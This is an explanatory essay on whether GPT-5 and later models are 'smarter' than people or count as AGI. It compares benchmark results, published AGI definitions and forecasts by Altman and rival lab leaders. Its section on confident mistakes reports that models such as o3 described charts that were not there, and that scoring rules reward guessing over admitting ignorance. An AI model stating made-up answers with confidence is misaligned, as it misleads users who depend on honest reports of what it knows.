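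GPT-6 Astra did much better a few months later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two ways of running it. When the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, it scored 62.7 percent at its maximum reasoning setting. When OpenAI's own software also preserved its earlier reasoning and compacted long conversations, it scored 98.6 percent at the same setting. The weights were the same both times, so the 36-point difference came from what the model could carry over from one move to the next.

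With the better memory, GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly by human standards, needing fewer actions on 96 percent of the levels than the median person who completed them. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here, because it assumed that an AI might solve a game but would need far more exploration to do it. A model can evidently learn a great deal within one task while its weights stay fixed. But these games have closed rules, and the same action always has the same effect. ARC Prize itself points out that the real world in general is not like that, and I would include offices.

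*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests AI systems on professional tasks written by more than 50 specialists and covering 89 occupational roles. Each task has five levels, so that a system can use on later levels what it learned on earlier ones. The best of 17 combinations of model and supporting software cleared 47.7 percent of the levels and finished all five in only 23.3 percent of the tasks. Without a human score, the results don't show how far behind an employee that is. Feedback and a chance to revise raised completion by a median of just 5.3 percentage points, which is more informative than the overall scores.

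Context windows have since become larger and more dependable. In results that the programmer Simon Willison discussed, GPT-6 Astra found the right information 96.3 percent of the time in texts of between 512,000 and a million tokens. By late 2026, the handicap Altman described therefore mattered less in practice, especially for work that fits into one long session, but the models still did not learn from their daily work in the way he meant.

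### Confident mistakes

Large language models sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence. In a test that OpenAI described when it launched GPT-5, researchers removed the charts from questions about charts. A person would ask where the chart was. OpenAI's earlier model o3 confidently answered anyway 86.7 percent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9 percent of the time. This large improvement supports the company's statement, reported by Semafor, that GPT-5 was less prone to being confidently wrong, but GPT-5 still sometimes described charts that were not there.

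Scoring rules probably encourage models to guess when they don't know the answer. The AIME has no penalty for wrong answers, so a contestant should always guess. If a company trains and ranks its models by similar rules, they will also score higher on average by guessing than by admitting ignorance.

Language models have also made mistakes because a question closely resembled a famous one. In an old riddle, a boy's father has just died, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because the boy is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is his mother. If the question instead states that the surgeon is the boy's father, a person who reads carefully repeats that answer, but language models have often answered "his mother."

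GPT-5's success at a task could also depend on how the request was worded. Cai and colleagues found that it could draw an object from a new viewpoint, which o3 had done much less well, but only when they phrased the request in particular ways. A person who can picture an object from above can do so however the request is worded. A single successful demonstration is therefore weaker evidence of ability in GPT-5 than in a person.

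Small error rates matter more in long jobs. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time. This is one reason researchers also measure how long a task a model can finish.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026 with a promise of fewer mistakes, according to a headline listed in Last Week in AI's *5 new models, 9 misalignment incidents, some Dots* (2026). This is OpenAI's own claim, and "fewer" doesn't specify a rate. The fall from o3 to GPT-5 makes it plausible that this gap has kept narrowing, but the evidence is much thinner than for the grid puzzles, and none of it suggests that the gap has closed.

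### Why were its abilities so uneven?

One explanation is that a model is good at whatever its training data cover well. The web has many chemistry textbooks and worked solutions to contest problems, but hardly anyone writes down how they know that one block is behind another, because everyone can see it. Cai and colleagues suggest that a lack of suitable training data may explain GPT-5's failures at folding and assembly. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that models reason well only in areas they have knowledge of.

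Fu and colleagues tested this idea directly, though on a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. The model's score on MindCube-Tiny rose from 46.3 to 72.8 percent after training on worked examples of spatial problems, some of them from the same source as the test. On BLINK, a spatial benchmark that supplied none of the training problems, the same training raised its score only from 68.3 to 68.8 percent. The right data helped a lot, but mostly on problems like those in the data. A person who had learned to picture a room would expect to do better on both tests.

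Another explanation is how models are rewarded during training. In the later stage, a model attempts a problem many times and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. This works best where a computer can easily check the result, such as a whole-number answer on the AIME or code that has to pass a set of tests. It is much harder to check automatically whether a letter to an angry customer was tactful. This explanation fits GPT-5's strengths in mathematics and programming well.

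That explanation does not cover the grid puzzles or the spatial tests, which GPT-5 failed even though a computer can mark them just as easily. GPT-5 presumably lacked a large supply of such problems to practise on. Once a company has that supply, rewards can close a gap quickly, and the rise on ARC-AGI-2 from 9.9 to over 90 percent within a year looks consistent with that. The scores alone don't show how much of the rise came from practice on similar puzzles and how much from a more general improvement.

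The third explanation concerns how models process images. A model that accepts images typically cuts each picture into small patches and converts every patch into a list of numbers, which it processes together with the words. Those numbers can capture that there is a sofa and a window, but the procedure doesn't require the model to work out where the camera stood, or that the sofa in one photograph is the same sofa as in the other.

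Fu and colleagues tested whether Qwen3.5-4B combines separate photographs of a room into a single scene. They trained a decoder to read three-dimensional positions from the model's internal numbers. It recovered 60.6 percent of the points in the first photograph, but only 11.2 percent of those in the other photographs when it had to place them in the same space. Training on worked examples raised the model's test score by more than 26 points but raised that figure only to 14.2 percent, so the model was getting more answers right without having assembled the room. When the researchers trained it specifically to hold a single scene, the figure rose to 65.1 percent and the test score rose further, to 82.3 percent. This is good evidence that the missing scene matters in a small model, but outsiders can't examine GPT-5's internals to check whether the same is true there.

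GPT-5's score of 9.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2 is the best support for the claim, which NewsBytes attributed to Altman, that AI lacked "all-around reasoning". Weak image recognition can't fully explain the score, because a model can receive the coloured grids as rows of digits. Nor does a lack of memory explain it, because a puzzle fits into the context window many times over. But this evidence was already going out of date when NewsBytes published the claim in June 2026.

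Converting images has not proved to be a fixed limit either. GPT-6 Astra beat people in the real scenes of *FlowBench* with ordinary visual input and no special geometric tools. The researchers could not tell whether its size, its training data or something else was responsible.

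## Can an AI be smarter than a person and still not be AGI?

Altman said in the Berlin interview that GPT-5 was smarter than him in many ways but could not do many things people do easily. Both statements can be true, because an AI can be better than a person in most ways and still have gaps that keep it from being general. Whether such an AI counts as "smarter", or as AGI, depends on how one weighs its strengths against its weaknesses.

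Suppose psychologists measure ten abilities on a scale where a typical educated adult scores 100 on each. An invented model scores 130 on eight of them and 20 on the other two, say remembering last week and picturing a room from another chair. Three simple rules give different verdicts on it:

| Rule | The model's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 108, against 100 for the person | Smarter than the person |
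| Share of abilities on which the model matches or beats the person | 80 percent | Smarter than the person |
| Weakest score | 20, against 100 for the person | Not general |

The average is the least trustworthy of these, because it counts a point on one ability the same as a point on any other. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that AI scores have no common unit. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is not 50 percent better at maths than someone who gets four. If the psychologists had chosen a scale on which the model's strong scores were 110, its average would be 92 and the person's would be higher, even though the model would still be ahead on eight of the ten abilities and far behind on the other two.

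Judging by the weakest score has a different problem because most people would fail. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would reach the median on all of them. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the actual share is higher, but still well below half. A person deaf from birth would score close to zero on a hearing test, and nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. A workable definition of AGI therefore has to allow some gaps, and much of the disagreement is about which ones.

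### Published definitions

The standard in OpenAI's charter, "most economically valuable work", is a version of the 80 percent rule that counts work instead of abilities. If every job needed three of the ten abilities, picked at random, the invented model would be fully equipped for only 47 percent of jobs, because the rest would need at least one of its weak abilities. If every job needed two, the figure would be 62 percent. The model would fail the charter's test in the first economy and might pass it in the second. The charter also requires a high degree of autonomy, so a model that works well only when a person hands it one small piece at a time would not qualify.

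In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd takes the charter to mean that an employer would prefer the AI for almost any job, and he considered this clearly unmet in spring 2026. His reading is stricter than the charter's wording, since "most" leaves room for a lot of work that people still do better. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, mentions that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also thought of AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. The paper rejects that approach because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions too.

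Google DeepMind's best-known definition of AGI comes from *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), which rates a system's performance separately from the range of tasks it can do. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th. AlphaGo performs at the Virtuoso level, but only at Go. Language models of about 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent, and Todd writes that a 2025 update of *Levels of AGI* left that assessment unchanged.

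The DeepMind levels compare a model with *skilled* adults. This matters for Altman's remark because GPT-5's large lead over educated outsiders on graduate science questions doesn't count under that standard. The model has to match chemists at chemistry and lawyers at law. Todd defends the higher standard by pointing out that firms don't fill most jobs with randomly selected people.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a newer proposal from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), focuses more on gaps in a model's abilities. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning and social cognition. The researchers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a model and a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report the percentage of people the model beats on each faculty. They think a model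 that falls below the median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real-world situations. So far they have published profiles only for imaginary systems, because good tests of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (understanding and controlling one's own thinking) are still scarce.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks, and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. On that view, the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks, because AI will gain the abilities that look easy last. If so, we should expect an AI to be smarter than Altman in many ways before it is AGI.

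Definitions of superintelligence require even broader ability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, uses the term only for systems vastly more capable than people at virtually all tasks. It also calls the term AGI "not very useful". Seven months later, Hendrycks and different co-authors published a definition of AGI.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that AI has already passed the AGI threshold. They wrote, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that artificial systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" if the comparison with people is fair and free of human-centred biases. They have a point about fairness, because many people would fail a test that allows no weak spots. Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's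 arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks measure particular skills under controlled conditions, so success on them does not entail general intelligence. GPT-5's results support his point, because its excellent exam scores did not predict its failures on simple grid puzzles.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Altman did not go that far, saying only that GPT-5 was smarter than he is in many ways. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim in the paper held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under DeepMind's levels and under definitions based on human psychology or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, it could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing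 workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so another researcher might sort some of them differently.

### GPT-5's score of 57 percent

Hendrycks and colleagues went furthest in quantifying the gap. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. They split intelligence into ten broad abilities, describe tasks for each, and give each ability up to 10 percentage points, so that a total of 100 percent means AGI.

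| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Popular culture and current affairs |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding hidden rules, adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Holding sounds, images and video in mind |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Everything |
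| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | Made-up facts, some kinds of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Spatial reasoning, odd or impossible scenes |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, music, the sounds within words |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

The model scored zero for storing memories on requests such as naming a person introduced to it the day before, or applying a format from a discussion earlier in the week. Altman described this gap in continuous learning at GPT-5's launch.

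Because of the 10-point limit, GPT-5 earned no extra credit for knowing far more than any well-educated adult. With the same limit, the invented model's average would fall from 108 to 84, because each 130 would count as 100. GPT-5 could therefore score 57 percent and still be far ahead of Altman in several areas. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise write that current AIs are narrower than educated people overall "but far smarter on some specific tasks".

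Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in ChatGPT's "Auto" mode, not at the high reasoning setting that OpenAI used for its benchmarks, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. People also have to grade many of the tasks by hand, and the researchers accept that other graders might reach different totals.

GPT-5's zero for "adaptation" looks doubtful. The example task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player sorts cards by a hidden rule and learns only whether each choice was right. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5 worked out all six rules in an easy version of the test and all eight in another. The difference may come from how the researchers presented the cards, in which case the zero reflects the set-up as well as the model. Only one percentage point depends on it.

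Critics have mostly attacked the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines an AI that scores 90 percent on speed and zero on storing memories. Its speed adds nine points to its AGI score even though it can't retain anything between sessions, and Reynolds doubts that such a system deserves to be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this, writing that the total could be misleading, that an AI with 90 percent overall and no long-term memory would suffer from "a form of 'amnesia'", and that evaluators should report the whole profile.

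GPT-5's score depends on how much weight each of the ten abilities in the table gets. If storing memories counted for 30 percent of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44 percent. If the total left out storing memories, GPT-5 would score 63 percent. But it could score near 100 percent only if the weights almost ignored seven of the ten abilities.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changed the average itself. The method uses the generalized mean, which for scores s₁ to s₁₀ is ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p). With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, the invented model drops from 108 to 89, and at p = −1 it drops to 62. It is smarter than the person by one kind of average and less smart by another. Fourati takes the mean of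 the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 then gets 24 percent and GPT-4 gets 7, starting from ordinary averages of 58 and 27. (The 58 is an earlier total for GPT-5, a point higher than the published 57.)

The idea is sound, since strength in mathematics does not make up for having no memory, but the figures depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A geometric mean is zero whenever any score is zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number and gets 16 percent for GPT-5. Replacing them with 1 percent would give about 39 percent. The stricter averages mainly reflect GPT-5's zero score, which the table already shows.

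In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to score higher, especially on memory when it runs inside software that stores notes, but not to reach 100 percent. Later models have surely gained points for vision and reasoning, since they do much better on the puzzles and spatial tests that GPT-5 failed.

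Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, is a rough measure of overall progress. GPT-5 scores 150, and Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at about 162 in June 2026. The index has no fixed human level and cannot be converted into a percentage of AGI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports discouraging results on the ability where GPT-5 scored zero. Epoch AI's researchers had models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and by July they saw little evidence that the models learned from experience.

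*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) argues that ordinary research and engineering will close most of the remaining gaps and that only long-term memory needs a breakthrough, on the scale of the first reasoning models. Adam Khoja, who also co-authored the definition, gives a 50 percent chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. A model scoring just over 95 percent could still have one ability at little more than half the human level.

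### One ability or many?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. If AI models had a similar factor, "smarter" would have a fairly clear meaning, at least when comparing models.

There is good evidence for a general factor in AI models' benchmark scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks and found that the best single weighted sum of scores accounted for 90 percent of the variation between models. The usual figure in people is 40 to 60 percent. An earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer summarises, found 66 percent. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics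 and coding, it was still 0.68.

Part of this agreement arises because models improve over time. Any model from 2025 beats any model from 2020 at nearly everything, so, as Epoch AI itself warns, a sample that spans several years will show high correlations however the models' abilities are structured. Krakauer divided the models by release date to see whether the pattern lasted. On four benchmarks, the main factor explained 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later group had just four models, so the drop is only suggestive.

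Other analyses disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found three, labelled reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and another that found only one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one dominant dimension and a smaller second one, named after Anthropic's Claude models. Ilić and Gignac doubted that their own factor was intelligence. They preferred to call it "achievement" because it resembled accumulated knowledge much more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

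Even a perfect general factor would not settle whether GPT-5 was general, because these methods pick up only the differences between models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing memories, so comparing the two would not reveal that gap. If every model had the same two scores of 20 as the invented one, a single factor could still explain all the variation between them, and the analysis would miss both weaknesses.

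### Altman's own tests

Altman has never held to one definition. In 2024 he said he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, and expected that people would not agree on the month or even the year of its arrival. In early 2025 he called AGI a "sloppy" term. He has nevertheless proposed several tests of his own, some for AGI and some for superintelligence:

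| When | Test | What an AI that passes would be | Did GPT-5 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Does better AI research than OpenAI's whole research team and runs OpenAI better than Altman | Superintelligence | No |
| September 2025, Berlin interview | Makes scientific discoveries that humans could not make alone | Superintelligence | No |
| September 2025, in Berlin with David Deutsch | Solves quantum gravity and explains how | AGI | No |
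| Later, Big Technology Podcast | None: AGI "kinda went whooshing by" | AGI | Unclear |
| Same podcast | Does better as US president, head of a major company or head of a large laboratory than any person with AI help | Superintelligence | No |

The August test, from Altman's interview with Cleo Abram, is the most useful for understanding his remark about GPT-5 because it includes his own job. He returned to the idea in October 2025, three weeks after the Berlin interview, when he told the economist Tyler Cowen that an AI chief executive that runs OpenAI much better than he does "clearly will happen someday" (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). So he did not think GPT-5 could do his job better than he could. The "many ways" in which he called GPT-5 smarter left out the work he is best known for, which makes the Berlin remark more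 modest and easier to believe.

Altman also told Abram that AI systems were superhuman at tasks that take a person one minute but had "a long way to go" on tasks that take a thousand hours. An AI with this gap could also be smarter than a person without being general, since most jobs consist of projects that last weeks or months.

Altman's exchange with Deutsch, a physicist known for his early work on quantum computing, set a very high bar for AGI, solving quantum gravity. Physicists have worked for decades on this problem of reconciling quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity, without agreeing on an answer. Almost no human could pass that test, so it can't be a test of human-level intelligence under any of the published definitions. It is much closer to the standard Altman set for *superintelligence* in the Berlin interview on the same visit, a discovery beyond what people can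 manage alone. The same achievement would have counted as AGI in one conversation and superintelligence in the other.

On the podcast, by contrast, Altman proposed that everyone agree AGI had gone by without changing the world much so far, and said, "okay, fine, we built AGIs", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He described a "fuzzy period" in which some people think AGI exists and others don't. No AI had solved quantum gravity in the meantime. He also said that "we never defined" AGI, though OpenAI's charter defines it, and GPT-5 did not meet that definition.

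None of these tests measures all-round reasoning, and the line about "all-around reasoning" that circulated in June 2026 came from NewsBytes, not Altman. The closest test requires an AI to explain how it solved quantum gravity, which would let people inspect its reasoning, but only on one problem in one field. At GPT-5's launch, Altman named continuous learning as a missing ingredient for AGI.

Altman's changes of criterion do little harm to his claim about GPT-5, which never depended on the word AGI, but they do much more harm to any forecast that uses it. Under the charter's definition, a prediction of AGI by a certain year can be proved wrong by checking who does most of the economically valuable work. If AGI arrives whenever enough people agree that it has, the same prediction can hardly fail. Aguilera Briones adds that a company's financial interest in a particular verdict doesn't make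 its definition false, but does make it less suitable as a public standard. OpenAI has raised money on the promise of building AGI, so it gains if people believe the goal is close, and perhaps also if they believe it has reached that goal and the next one is worth funding.

Altman's standard for superintelligence became stricter over the same months. In August 2025, an AI had to outdo him and his researchers. On the podcast, it had to outdo any person using AI, who gets better whenever the AI does. A model could surpass every unaided chief executive and still not meet the later standard if a human partner could improve its decisions.

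## What exactly did he forecast for 2030?

In his one-sentence forecast, Altman told Burgard he would be very surprised if there were no models by 2030 that are "extraordinarily capable and do things that we ourselves cannot do". Journalists have taken this to mean that AI will do some things no human can do, that it will outperform people at most tasks, or that it will outperform them at everything.

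An AI could fit some of these descriptions without fitting the others. A program that found new laws of physics but couldn't book a flight would do some things no human can do and still be worse than people at most tasks. An AI office assistant that never produced an original idea might be better than people at most tasks without doing anything beyond human ability. Only an AI that was better than people at everything would fit all three descriptions. Someone could therefore, without contradiction, be 95 percent sure that AI will do some things no human can and give it a 10 percent chance of being better at everything.

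### "Things that we ourselves cannot do"

Altman's words support only the claim that AI will do some things humans cannot. He did not say "most things" or "all things", and his example, given a moment earlier, was scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own.

Without that example, feats computers had already achieved would have been enough to fulfill the forecast before he made it. By 2025, chess programs had been beating every human player for many years, and any computer could multiply thousand-digit numbers faster than a person could read them.

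Altman's sentence about 2030 answered Burgard's question about the year in which he expected "this superintelligence", which gives some support to a broader reading. By then, Altman had replaced Burgard's definition, smarter than humans in every respect, with his own test, the discoveries. A reporter who remembered only Burgard's definition could think that Altman had accepted it.

Most of the coverage interpreted the forecast more broadly. The phrase "surpass human intelligence" in Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline could mean outperforming people at most tasks or at all of them. At TechSpot, midian182 wrote that Altman expected "an actual superintelligent AI" before the end of the decade. Digital Watch's *Sam Altman predicts AGI could arrive before 2030* went furthest, reporting that he forecast AGI "capable of outperforming humans in all areas". It also reported that he called GPT-5 smarter than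 "most people", when he had said "a lot of other people".

The date is vague too. Altman said "by the end of this decade, so, by 2030", which could mean the last day of 2029 or the last day of 2030. Either way, he was giving the latest date he expected, so his best guess must have been earlier. He had said that discoveries beyond human reach would become very plausible in "another couple of years", or around September 2027. His 2030 forecast looks like roughly the same prediction with a safety margin of two or three years.

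Altman gave no probability, though "very surprised" suggests high confidence. POLITICO's article, in the copy by meetrajeshwar, calls him "wary of making predictions", and he told Burgard that it was difficult to name an exact month or year, however steep the progress. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If 2030 passes without such models, a forecaster who had said 99 percent would score 0.98, and one who had said 80 percent would score 0.64. "Very surprised" could mean either probability, so Altman's forecast can't be scored this way.

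### The forecasts beside it

Altman made four other forecasts in the same few minutes. None came with a test, so the observations below are what a fair judge might look for:

| Forecast | Date | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in 2026 is about as fast as in 2024 and 2025 | End of 2026 | Leading models gain about as much on a broad index of benchmarks as in each of those years | A clearly smaller gain |
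| Models exist that would have looked "quite surprising" in September 2025 | End of 2026 | Models do things that forecasts written in 2025 placed years later | Models do roughly what those forecasts expected, or less |
| It is "very plausible" for AI to make discoveries that humans cannot make alone | About September 2027 | AI supplies the decisive idea for a problem on which specialists had long failed | No result of that kind by the end of 2027 |
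| AI does 30 or 40 percent of the tasks in the 2025 economy | "Not very distant future" | A survey of those tasks, weighted by working hours, finds AI doing at least 30 percent | None, unless somebody sets a date |

The forecast about the speed of progress is the easiest to check, although the answer depends partly on the index used. It is harder to check whether an advance was surprising, because that depends on the person. An OpenAI engineer who had seen unreleased models in September 2025 would be much harder to surprise than a member of the public. Because almost any advance looks predictable a year later, the best protection against hindsight is to compare the advance with forecasts people wrote down at the time.

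Altman's wording about discoveries makes the forecast hard to test. "Plausible" only describes what could happen, so the forecast might be right even if AI discovers nothing. It is also nearly impossible to prove that people "cannot" make a discovery on their own, since mathematicians who have failed at a problem for thirty years might still have solved it later without AI. A more practical test is whether AI solves a problem that many able people had worked on for a long time, with a record of who contributed what. If a researcher chose the method and the AI did the calculations, they made the discovery together, which doesn't meet Altman's standard.

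### Why tasks and not jobs?

When Burgard asked about disappearing jobs, Altman first answered that jobs always change. He recalled a statistic that about half of all jobs turn over every 75 years even without AI, and he expected faster change now. If the pace in that statistic were steady, about 24 percent of jobs would turn over in 30 years. At double the pace, about 43 percent would.

Altman found it more useful to ask what share of each person's daily tasks AI would do. He expected AI to take over parts of many jobs and free people for other work. He also expected some jobs to disappear and new ones to replace them. A count of jobs misses most of this change, because a job that has changed almost completely still counts as one job.

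Altman's figure is compatible with different levels of job loss. Suppose an accounts office has 100 employees who each divide the day equally between ten tasks. AI could do 40 percent of the work by taking over four tasks from every employee, in which case all 100 jobs would still exist in some form. It could also do 40 percent by taking over all ten tasks from 40 employees, which would eliminate their jobs.

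Employment may fall even if AI takes over the same share of everyone's work. Sixty people could now do what remains of the old work, so the office would keep all 100 only if it had two thirds more of that work or gave people new tasks. Counting tasks therefore doesn't answer Burgard's question. It also makes automation sound gentler, which helps Altman because his company sells it.

The task count has a weakness too, because it depends on how the work is divided. Answering a routine email and negotiating a lease could each count as one task. Weighting tasks by hours would give the lease more importance, and weighting them by pay might give it even more.

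Nigam's *AI could replace 40 per cent of jobs* drops the distinction entirely. Its summary adds "within a few years", which Altman did not say, and both the summary and the headline give only the higher of his two numbers. Altman also said only that he could "easily imagine" this, which is weaker than predicting it.

### His own earlier dates

Altman and OpenAI had been giving dates for superintelligence for years. In May 2023, OpenAI wrote that it might be achievable within ten years, according to Lockwood, who collects such forecasts on a personal website. On 23 September 2024, Altman (2024) wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". The sentence continues, "it may take longer, but I'm confident we'll get there", as quoted in Morris (2024), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*.

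Counting from the day of the essay, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 5,000 in June 2038. One thousand days, which VentureBeat noted is roughly 2.7 years, would end in June 2027, but one thousand is not "a few thousand". Altman's phrase therefore covers most of a decade, and only the earliest part of that range agrees with the date he gave in Berlin.

OpenAI had previously used "superintelligence" to mean AI "vastly smarter than humans", according to VentureBeat. Altman's Berlin test was easier, and he thought AI might plausibly pass it by about 2027. His stated date for superintelligence had become at least two and a half years earlier over twelve months, but much of that shift may come from the change of definition.

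He has made separate forecasts about AGI. In December 2024 he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", with a long gap between it and superintelligence, according to TIME. In an interview that Bloomberg published on 5 January 2025, he said that AGI would "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. That forecast has an end date and a rough probability, since "probably" means a chance of more than 50%.

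The forecast is hard to check because AGI has no agreed definition. In the same interview, Altman said of the five levels OpenAI uses to track its progress that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI", as PYMNTS quotes him. People who disagree about which level is AGI may also disagree about whether it arrived before January 2029.

Altman's Bloomberg forecast was bolder than his Berlin one if AGI is defined as in OpenAI's charter, because it gave an earlier date for a demanding milestone. Fortune, however, introduced the Berlin forecast as possibly his boldest prediction yet of when AI would surpass human intelligence.

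In *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, Altman wrote that 2026 "will likely see" systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 "may see" robots that can do tasks in the real world. For 2030, he predicted only that one person would be able to get much more done than in 2020, which is a forecast about people with good tools. He thought the 2030s would probably be wildly different from any earlier time, but that people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

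Having a novel insight is easier than making a discovery beyond human reach, since PhD students have new ideas all the time. The essay and the interview are therefore consistent and describe two steps. AI would first have new ideas in 2026 and then, from about 2027, make discoveries that people could not have made alone.

He has since been more specific about AI research, setting a target of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* reports that in August 2026 he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of that year. In December 2026 he was still unwilling to predict confidently how fast much smarter models would transform technology, according to Sanders (2026) in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*.

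### What his rivals expected

The rivals in Fortune's headline mostly gave dates earlier than 2030, but they were forecasting different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Date given in 2025 | Date given in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things; in 2026, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" | 2026 or 2027 | Mid-2027 to mid-2028, if current trends hold |
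| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than the smartest human | 2026 | None in the remarks that Fortune quoted in June |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | 2030 to 2035 | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Amodei's forecast is far more demanding than Altman's because it requires AI to be better than people at almost everything. Lockwood quotes him as saying in January 2025 that this would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027 and need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Fortune gave his date as "by 2027", but the web address of the article it links to ends in "shortly after 2027".

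A year later he was less exact. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expected what he calls powerful AI "in much less than 5 years", according to Lockwood, and described it as technologically able to do most or all jobs. He added that it might then take one to five years to spread into actual white-collar work. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) made the forecast conditional, calling powerful AI likely if the scaling laws, by which models improve predictably with more computing power, hold for "only a year or two longer". This moved his early date of 2026 back by at least half a year.

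Musk's statements are the hardest to compare. According to TIME, both he and Amodei said before January 2025 that AI could outsmart humans by 2026, which is a weak forecast because "could" only means it's possible. Musk's remark about money in the Fortune rerun has no deadline and isn't about whether an AI is smarter than anyone.

Hassabis has changed his forecast the most. He used to expect AI that matched humans at any task in five to ten years, which Lockwood gives as 2030 to 2035. In April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years, and in June he narrowed this to three to five years, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻. By October he was telling the *Wall Street Journal* two to three years, which moved the latest date in his range from mid-2031 to late 2029.

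Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, explains that by AGI Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. An AI would have to match people without serious gaps, but not surpass them. GPT-5 would fail however well it did in chemistry, because it scored zero for storing memories. In 2025 Hassabis was more cautious than Altman, giving a later date for AGI, which is harder to reach than what Altman forecast. By October 2026 he expected AGI before Altman's 2030 deadline.

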